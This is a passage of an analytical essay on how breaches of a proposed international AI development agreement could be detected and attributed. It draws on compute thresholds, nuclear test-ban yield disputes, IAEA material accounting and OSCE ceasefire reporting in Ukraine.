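# Attributing and responding to minor violations of an international AI development agreement

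## What an AI development agreement would restrict, and where diplomacy stands

An international AI development agreement is a treaty, or a looser pact between governments, under which states accept limits on how they and their companies build advanced AI systems. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have published drafts, and in 2026 the United States and China opened official talks on the risks of AI. Any agreement would have to deal with small breaches. A laboratory might exceed a limit by a few percent or file a declaration a week late, and the other parties would have to decide whether this was a mistake or the start of serious cheating. How they should decide depends first on what the parties have promised.

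### Why computation is the usual thing to limit

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numerical settings, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. This whole process is called a training run. Engineers measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform.

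The largest training runs need thousands of specialised AI chips working together. Draft agreements often measure computing capacity by comparison with one of these chips, Nvidia's H100. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, though developers get perhaps half of that in practice. A thousand H100s would therefore complete 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks.

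Chips are much easier to track than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories. A large training run also takes up space and uses a lot of power. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) calls it "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished.

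Computation is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what governments worry about. Better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Some models also improve when they use more computation to answer a question, without any new training. A laboratory could therefore comply with every limit on training and still produce a model that those limits were meant to prevent.

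### The reference agreement

The most useful worked example, hereafter "the reference agreement", is a draft by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the text and the reasoning behind it. The paper defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues believe that building it with present methods would probably be catastrophic, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI applications in use. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

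The draft forbids new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft limits post-training, the further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP.

These numbers are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the Strict Threshold. By 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The team chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

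Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, a developer planning a run in the middle band would have to report it to an international technical body and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run. The technical body then monitors it, may ask for data on the model at agreed checkpoints, and can pause the work if it finds something alarming. It may also authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for narrow medical or safety purposes.

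A second set of rules covers the hardware. States must move any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost on the order of $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares that much hardware to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The rule therefore applies to organizations much smaller than the large technology companies, but not to most home computers. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips in a facility are doing, the facility must shut down. The technical body also tracks chip production and approves sales and transfers.

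The third set of rules concerns research, since a good enough idea could make the limits on computation irrelevant. The draft restricts work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many separate sites, and on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or sharply cut the computation they need. Some of this research would continue under supervision and some would stop. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Compliance with these rules is harder to measure than with the rest of the draft, because an inspector can estimate how many operations a cluster performed but has to use judgement to decide whether a paper brings superintelligence closer.

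An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the arrangement by unanimous consent. It oversees the Coalition Technical Body, appoints its director-general and can veto its decisions. It also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request. The director-general can change key thresholds in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the Council agrees. The draft provides for a dispute procedure, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. In the most important cases, the accused would presumably be one of the Council's two founding members.

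### A lighter design

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, analyses a much less demanding agreement. Under it, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed size on covered chips, and would let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not limit the size of declared and monitored runs.

Each country's laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would check a narrow selection of those records against chip inventories and request access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

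This gives each side warning. Daley thinks the exchange is plausible if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither believes that a short lead would turn into a lasting monopoly. If a lead could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to take part. He offers the design as a test case for thinking about verification, and says that a real regime would also need the other states that host chips and cloud services to take part.

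His main worry also applies to the reference agreement. The cluster that trains a declared model may serve military programmes or hold a company's most valuable secrets, so an inspector who checks the size of a run can learn much more than that. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. Better monitoring technology does not reliably break this cycle, because the same analysis that detects a hidden run can extract more secrets from harmless data.

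The two designs also differ in which breaches are serious. Under the reference agreement, the size of a run matters in itself, so declaring a small run late looks like a clerical matter. A late declaration is more serious under Daley's design, because declarations are most of what the parties gain from the agreement.

### Diplomacy in 2026

Actual diplomacy is far from either. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). They held the first session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

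The main step came later that month, when President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", because President Trump prefers that name for AI as a whole. The term does not refer to superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

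Neither announcement limits anyone's training runs or provides for verification or enforcement. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Days after the visit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with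 U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, were somewhat higher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, a plan covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting produced little. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC, though several headlines presented it as an agreement. He said that both leaders thought it good to have at least that much, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

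The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the official Chinese account, available in Russian as Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. None of this concerns the development of AI models, and nobody has described a way to check compliance.

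It is still unconfirmed whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November it had not yet happened, and no public statement had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi may have counted their own conversation as that round. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

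The incident channel fits into MIRI's account of how the world might reach a full agreement. In that account, secure lines between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs come early, and binding limits follow much later. By that sequence, the two governments have agreed to part of an early stage.

### Small breaches and the steps that follow

A minor violation is a breach too small by itself to defeat the agreement's purpose. An ambiguous violation is an incident that the available evidence cannot clearly distinguish from error, accident or permitted activity. An incident can be one without being the other. For example, a laboratory may openly admit to a trivial overrun, or a few satellite images may be the only evidence of a possible secret data centre, which would be a serious violation. Five invented cases under the reference agreement show the range of minor and ambiguous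 violations.

- An overrun. A laboratory has approval for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hardware faults force it to repeat part of the work, and the total reaches 1.04 × 10^24, four percent above the Strict Threshold. The laboratory argues that the repeated work should not count.
- A late declaration. A team expects its run to stay below 10^22 FLOP, extends it after good early results, and tells the technical body a week after crossing the line.
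- An unregistered cluster. Two university departments own ten H100s each, which is legal, and a technician links them together. Twenty chips would need about three years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hundred such clusters working together, if their operators could make that efficient, would need about twelve days.
- A disputed research project. Scientists find a cheaper way to train models that read medical scans. Another government says that the method works just as well for general-purpose models and is therefore off limits.
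- A company acting against its government's orders. The authorities refuse permission for a run and the company goes ahead anyway. The draft obliges states neither to conduct such training nor to permit it, so the argument turns on whether the government did enough to stop it.

Handling any case involves five steps. The first is a signal, such as an odd reading in a power log or a message from a whistleblower. Somebody then reports it to the other parties or to the technical body. Attribution means establishing who carried out the act, whether a state is responsible for it and whether anyone intended it. A finding is a formal decision by an authorised body that a breach did or did not occur. The last step is the response, which can be as mild as a request for an explanation. Governments will not always keep to this order, and an angry one may respond long before there is a finding. Every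 step is urgent, because a regime provides "information, not a warning", in Daley's words, if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

No AI agreement has yet gone through these steps, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Ceasefires are useful because they produce many small incidents and because the other side can shoot back within minutes. Local units often cause these incidents without orders from their commanders, much as a company might violate an AI agreement in defiance of its government.

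Arms control offers fewer and slower cases, but they depend on the kind of technical evidence that an AI inspector would have to argue about. In early 1963 American and Soviet negotiators were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. As Daley points out, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not numbers from seismologists. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

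## Telling a violation from a measurement error

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the yield, or explosive energy, of each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size and recognise it as nuclear, but measuring its yield was much harder. For most of the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of violations that better measurements did not support. An AI agreement with a limit in FLOP would have a similar problem, because outsiders would have to estimate the number of operations from indirect signs.

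### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

Seismologists estimated a yield in two steps. They averaged the strength of the seismic waves at many stations to get a magnitude, then converted the magnitude into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known yield. For Shagan River in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, Lynn Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, later put the relationship at

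magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log10(yield in kilotons).

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in kilotons.

The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of a blast's seismic energy. The rock under the Soviet sites is old and cold and transmits the energy well, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than a Nevada one of the same yield. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska. Sykes used a difference of about 0.35 magnitude units between Nevada and Shagan River, and ignoring it would inflate estimates of Soviet yields by a factor of about 2.8.

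The measurements had random error as well as this bias. American officials said their method was accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

Weapon designers were uncertain too, because they could not predict exactly how powerful a device would be. The two governments therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *TTBT*. Nobody defined "slight", and in 1976 President Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told the American ambassador not to commit to any permissible size (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). The United States would review each breach to make sure that it was not part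 of a wider attempt to get around the treaty, and would itself go on testing at design yields up to 150 kilotons.

This allowance covered mistakes by the country doing the testing, but not by the country measuring the tests. Even an unbiased observer would overestimate the yield of about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and so mistake them for breaches. The negotiators had also planned an exchange of data on past tests, which would have let each side calibrate its formula to the rock at the other's test sites. But the exchange would take place only when the treaty was ratified, and senators hesitated to ratify it partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately. The two governments observed the limit for twelve years before they exchanged the data in 1988, and they ratified the treaty in 1990.

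Almost immediately, in 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the protest. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for geology. But to avoid missing a violation, they recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, according to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993). If that means half of Sykes's 0.35 units, a 100-kiloton test would still have looked like a 167-kiloton test.

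In January 1984, President Reagan publicly charged that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). His government repeated the finding a year later in a secret directive, *NSDD 161*, but conceded that there were ambiguities in the pattern of Soviet testing and uncertainties in verification.

Some of the public case rested on a misunderstanding of the factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. But as van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or lower, and is just as likely to be measured above 600. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency treated uncertainty as evidence of a violation, telling Congress that a violation was likely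 on the grounds that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

Better seismology suggested that the apparent Soviet violations could be measurement error. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh attributed what they called incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to account for geology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, as did roughly the same number of American tests measured the same way. All of these estimates fell within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit. By 1991, Sykes had reduced the number of Soviet tests with estimates above the limit to five by using two types of seismic wave and correcting separately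 for different parts of the test site. Those estimates ranged from 157 to 170 kilotons, and all were consistent with compliance.

These sources overlap, since van der Vink directed the congressional study and Sykes sat on its advisory panel. But scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, reached the same conclusion from their own statistics.

The accusers disputed the correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a 1984 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the Carter administration had adjusted its arithmetic to turn 300-kiloton violations into compliance, and that within a year the Soviets were again exceeding the limit by a factor of two. Suspicion is reasonable when a government revises its method and the violations disappear, but Sykes's later estimates count heavily against this account. He estimated that the Soviet Union tested nothing above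 120 kilotons at Shagan River between the treaty's start and June 1979. Without any correction for geology, a 110-kiloton test would have looked like one of about 300 kilotons.

An American test then also appeared to violate the treaty. In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch a demonstration of CORRTEX, an on-site method that tracks the shock wave with a cable in a nearby hole. The United States preferred it to seismology. CORRTEX measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty.

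Nobody has shown that either side always complied. Edward Ifft, who helped negotiate the treaty, wrote in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that it was still unknown whether the Soviets had exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose, and unclear how often the Americans had accidentally exceeded it. Even Sykes's improved method could not reliably detect an excess of 10 percent. An inspector with measurements no more precise than that would learn of the four-percent overrun in one of the five invented AI cases only from the laboratory's own records.

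A series of tests gives much better evidence than one. With a factor-of-two error, a single 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five of reading below 150 kilotons. The chance that five such tests all read below 150 is roughly one in 2,500, compared with one in 32 for five tests at exactly 150. More tests help only with random error. If the conversion formula is wrong, every reading is wrong in the same direction, and many apparent violations may all come from that one mistake.

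### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have the same trouble with quantities of plutonium and uranium, and they plan for it in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. At a plant that processes such material in bulk, its inspectors compare the books with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

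The difference between the amount of material in a plant's records and the amount measured is almost never zero, even when nothing has been diverted. Scales and chemical assays are imprecise, and some material sticks inside pipes. Inspectors therefore estimate how much the difference would vary through measurement error alone, usually as a standard deviation, and set an alarm at two or three times that amount. If errors follow a bell curve and nothing has been diverted, an alarm set at two standard deviations goes off in about 2 percent of checks, and one set at three goes off in about one check in 700.

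Raising the alarm level reduces both the false-alarm rate, which is the chance that monitoring flags a party that complied, and the detection probability, which is the chance that it flags a real violation. Setting the level therefore means trading false alarms against missed violations. The IAEA has goals for both, for the time allowed for detection, and for the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone could make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such, not as requirements. Inspection planners have typically aimed to detect 95 percent of diversions of a significant quantity, with false-alarm rates between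 about 0.1 and 5 percent.

At a big plant these goals are out of reach. A loss must be about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the measurement error to be detected 95 percent of the time with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard deviation were 1 percent of that, or 80 kilograms, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more from its accounts, which is over 30 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants. The same centre endorses his finding in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

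The system still works better than the test-ban dispute did, because a large discrepancy leads to a second stage of checking and isn't itself an accusation. The inspectors also compare the operator's measurements with their own, which may expose a plant that reports false numbers to make its books balance.

### Where the errors would come from in AI

With the chip tracking that Scher and colleagues propose, an inspector would know how many chips a laboratory has. To calculate how many operations those chips performed, the inspector would also need to know how long they ran and what fraction of their maximum speed they achieved. Suppose an inspector establishes that 1,000 H100s worked on one model for 30 days. At full speed they would have performed 2.6 × 10^24 operations. If they ran at 30 percent of that speed, the total is about 7.8 × 10^23, which is legal with approval. At 50 percent it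 is 1.3 × 10^24, which is forbidden. Both percentages are plausible for a real training run.

A power meter narrows the range of operations the chips could have performed, since busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. But the relationship between power and operations depends on the program and the design of the cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists modelling this relationship among the unsolved problems.

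Logs would help more. In compute accounting, a data centre logs everything its chips did, inspectors confirm the entries, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could confirm an entry by re-running part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call such a data centre "a tall order".

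This is the nuclear inspectors' method applied to chip-hours, and it has the same problem of scale. A facility with 10,000 H100s running at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the operator cannot account for 1 percent of that, the missing operations would be enough for a run above the Strict Threshold. Crashes, maintenance and poor record-keeping could easily produce a gap of that size.

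The total also depends on which operations are counted. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per internal setting of the model per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. A model with 10 billion settings and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10^23 operations. However, engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which can add a third to the work and bring the chips' actual total to 1.2 × 10^24. Crashes and abandoned experiments add more operations that the rule of thumb leaves out. Unless the agreement states which total it means, an honest laboratory and an honest inspector can disagree about whether a violation took place.

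Splitting a training run across several sites can also hide it. Four sites that each perform 3 × 10^23 operations may look like four ordinary approved runs, even though together they trained one model with 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state to cheat like this, and they think improvements in distributed training will make it easier, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Inspectors also need evidence of traffic between the sites, and they must still find out who was running the job.

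Running a finished model, known as inference, uses the same chips as training. The two are also becoming harder to tell apart, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to score, which looks a lot like serving customers from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could separate the two if a state were trying to disguise them, although temporary access to the code would give inspectors labelled examples to learn from. They find it especially promising to restrict the data connections of a group of chips, perhaps 128 at a time. The chips could communicate quickly with each other, but their outside link would carry enough data for text answers and too little to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors could then check the cable without having to interpret the computation.

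The disputed medical-scan research is even harder to judge because the disagreement is over where the forbidden category ends, so there is no error range to calculate. Inspectors could collect every paper and every line of code and still disagree.

Efficiency gains make a computation threshold outdated even when measurement is perfect. If developers halved the computation needed for a given capability every year (an assumption for illustration), then three years later a legal run of 9 × 10^23 operations would produce what had once taken 7.2 × 10^24. Baker and colleagues accept that verifying a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose, and they leave that question to separate research. The question still affects how people interpret small breaches, because a four-percent overrun means little if the threshold is out of date by a factor of eight.

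### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose monitors watch about 830 facilities for a year, or about 10,000 facility-months, and real violations occur in 10 of those facility-months. If the monitors detect 90 percent of violations, they flag 9 of the 10. If they also raise false alarms in 1 percent of the other 9,990 facility-months, that adds about 100. They get about 109 alarms over the year, roughly two a week, and only about 8 percent of them are real violations.

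Catching all 10 violations would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent instead would raise it to 47 percent. With 95 percent detection and the 5 percent false-alarm rate that some nuclear planners have accepted, fewer than 2 percent of alarms would be real. A government that punished every party at its first alarm would mostly punish parties that had complied.

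Follow-up evidence can make a violation much more probable than the first alarm alone does. Suppose investigators look into one of the 109 and find a shipping record for undeclared chips, and that such a record is ten times as likely to turn up where there is a violation as where there is none. The discovery raises the odds of a violation from 9:100 to 90:100, a probability of about 47 percent. Another piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 90 percent.

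That arithmetic holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning an innocent cause of one does not also produce the others. Two power meters with the same faulty calibration count as one piece of evidence. The American case against the Soviet tests had this weakness, because every high estimate depended on the same correction for geology.

The result also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody would know in the first years of an agreement. If there were 100 real violations in the 10,000 facility-months instead of 10, almost half of all alarms would be real. A government that already expects its rival to cheat will therefore find the same alarm much more convincing than a neutral inspector does, even if both are acting in good faith.

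### The claim that nobody could verify an AI agreement

Some critics think this exercise is pointless. A week before the Beijing summit in May 2026, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advised the American government to talk but sign nothing. Its main reason was that a compliant AI research programme is "indistinguishable from one that violates" a treaty. It argued that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that naval treaties once limited, and that a party that cheated would gain on one that complied. It cited as a precedent the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union used as cover for an enormous secret weapons programme.

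In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) similarly argue that computing time, trained models and engineering talent do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings. They say one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument.

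The critics are convincing about research and about what people do with a finished model, but less so about large training runs, which need a lot of hardware in known places. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, so its failure is weak evidence about an agreement that has them. Dodge and Hochberg also want strict export controls on AI chips, and a government that could trace chips well enough to enforce those controls could use the same information to check compliance with a treaty. They do have evidence that tracing is difficult. In 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services.

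The most detailed reply comes from Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews and the existing literature. They divide verification into checking that operators have accurately declared how they use their chips, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six layers. One is security features built into the chips. Two use outside devices, one to intercept data moving between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They believe that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent.

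If that is right, it also partly solves the false-alarm problem. Suppose there are three independent layers, each with a 50 percent detection probability and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If an alarm from any one layer counts, the monitors catch 88 percent of violations, but only about 3 percent of their alarms are real. If they wait until at least two layers raise an alarm, they catch half of the violations, and 63 percent of their alarms are real. A sensible regime might ask questions after any single alarm but accuse someone only after alarms from at least two layers.

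Most of this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to be able to defeat the chip-based and device-based layers until research advances substantially. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully. Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the Strict Threshold, so the reference agreement forbids a range of runs that these methods were not designed to catch, even if they worked perfectly.

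American and Chinese researchers are now working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss approaches based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and call for more research and testing. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors into the data centres. Both governments would have to accept the resulting risk of spying.

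## How small violations are reported, and what publicity does

An inspector with a doubtful reading has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and how soon. Existing arrangements differ widely. International monitors in Ukraine published their observations the next day. An American-chaired committee met mostly in private to discuss violations of the ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In many regulated industries, companies report their own violations to a national regulator.

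| | Monitors in Ukraine | Committee in Lebanon | Self-reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observes | International civilian monitors with cameras and drones | The two armies and UN peacekeepers | The company itself |
| Who receives the report | Everyone | The committee's five members | A national regulator |
| What it may say | Facts, without blame | Whatever the members raise; the US embassy publishes summaries | Whatever the company declares |
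| How soon it appears | The next day | After a meeting, if one takes place | By a legal deadline, often never in public |

### Daily public reports in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include Russia and Ukraine, sent a monitoring mission to Ukraine in March 2014. Russian-backed separatists soon seized part of the eastern Donbas region. For most of its deployment, the mission monitored the ceasefires agreed in Minsk in 2014 and 2015. It began with 100 monitors and had 689 when its mandate ended in February 2022, according to *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND.

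The mission reported daily. The OSCE (2020) report of 28 July 2020, for example, covered events up to 19:30 the previous evening. It listed 111 ceasefire violations, 21 of them explosions, and 22 weapons on the wrong side of agreed withdrawal lines, but did not assign blame. "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts," the OSCE (2020) explained in a status report that month.

Nobody else had the job of assigning blame either. According to Charap and colleagues, the mission's reports went to a negotiating group that had no procedure for acting on them. The OSCE decides by consensus, so Russia could block a stronger mandate.

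OSCE monitors recorded at least 401,000 ceasefire violations in Donbas in 2017, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE observers record over 400,000 ceasefire breaches in Donbas in 2017*. The OSCE's *Trends and observations* lists 299,633 for 2019, 4 percent fewer than in 2018. Daily publicity did not stop the shooting, although there might have been more shooting without the monitors.

The two sides renewed their commitment several times. A renewal in March 2019 cut violations by 61 percent, but they were back to their old level after four days. Another that July cut them by 80 percent and lasted 40 days.

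A third attempt, in July 2020, was more detailed. The OSCE's *Press Statement of Special Representative Grau* (2020) sets out the measures. They banned offensive operations, which were defined broadly enough to include improving a position or moving armed people towards the other side. Military leaders on both sides had to announce publicly that they had given matching orders. The measures also provided for disciplining soldiers who broke the ceasefire and for the two sides to contact each other before either returned fire.

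In the two weeks before the measures took effect, the monitors recorded about 570 violations a day. They recorded 111 in the first reporting period and ten in the second. On 30 July, the OSCE (2020) reported one violation in the third. According to the Kyiv Post, the daily average fell from 623 before the measures to 33 over the rest of the year.

The calm did not last, and ceasefire violations became more frequent during 2021. By 17 January there had been 6,294, an average of 36 a day (Tolub, 2021). By early August the total was at least 48,749 (OstroV, *OSCE SMM records almost 49 thousand facts of violations in Donbas*, 2021), which implies about 210 a day since January. The daily average was over 250 in September (Mezha, *Over 250 ceasefire violations per day during September*, 2021) and almost 400 in late October, judging by the two-week total that the OSCE (2021) published. In February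 2022 Russia launched its full-scale invasion.

The mission published its reports every day before, during and after the quiet months, so publicity cannot explain why violations fell by about 95 percent or why they rose again. The orders, the threat of discipline and the contact between the two sides are more likely causes of the fall, though nobody can separate their effects. The published reports did let outsiders see that the measures had worked and, later, that they were failing.

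### What the counts measured

The OSCE counted each explosion, burst of gunfire or shell in flight that it observed as a separate ceasefire violation, so one exchange of fire could produce dozens. In Ukrinform's *Ukraine at OSCE* (2021), a Ukrainian diplomat counted only 882 violations by Russian forces between 27 July 2020 and 10 March 2021, while the OSCE had recorded several thousand by both sides in a shorter period. Ukraine counted only one side's violations and presumably treated a whole attack as one. An AI agreement would also need a counting rule, because a laboratory that exceeds its limit for three days could be said to have committed one violation or 72 hourly ones.

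Some of the violations were also fairly harmless. The OSCE (2021) reported 338 violations for 15 December 2021, and its monitors attributed 194 of them to live-fire training exercises. These exercises broke the rules because they were held too close to the front, but they were not attacks.

A raw total can hide a change in how serious the violations are. In 2019 the total fell by only 4 percent, but explosions from tanks, mortars and artillery fell by 61 percent, to 3,373. If each of those explosions counts as ten ordinary violations, the weighted total falls by about 15 percent. If each counts as a hundred, it falls by about 46 percent. The weighted figures are more informative than the raw one, but whoever chooses the weights has a large influence on how much improvement they show.

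For an AI agreement, publishing separate totals for each type of violation would be safer than combining them in one index. Forty late declarations and one secret training run should not appear as 41 violations, and rival governments would probably never agree on how many late declarations equal a secret run.

Totals also depend on how much the monitors can see. About 55 percent of the violations recorded in 2019 took place at night, and cameras and staff at bases near the front recorded most of these. Without them, the total would have been much lower. Suppose the real number of violations falls from 1,000 to 800, while new cameras raise the share that monitors detect from 40 to 60 percent. The recorded number would rise from 400 to 480 even though there were fewer violations.

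Blocking the monitors has the opposite effect. The mission met more than 1,000 restrictions on its movement in 2019, about 90 percent of them in areas outside government control. It met almost 850 in 2020, 96 percent of them in those areas, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021). Both sides also interfered with its drones. In one period in autumn 2021, the OSCE (2021) judged that small-arms fire had been aimed at them three times in government-held areas and seven times elsewhere.

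The mission published these figures too, and inspectors under an AI agreement should do the same, because a report of no violations means little if they could enter only half of the data centres. Charap and colleagues recommend that a future ceasefire treat interference with sensors as a violation in itself. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to disconnecting a power meter.

### A committee chaired by an ally

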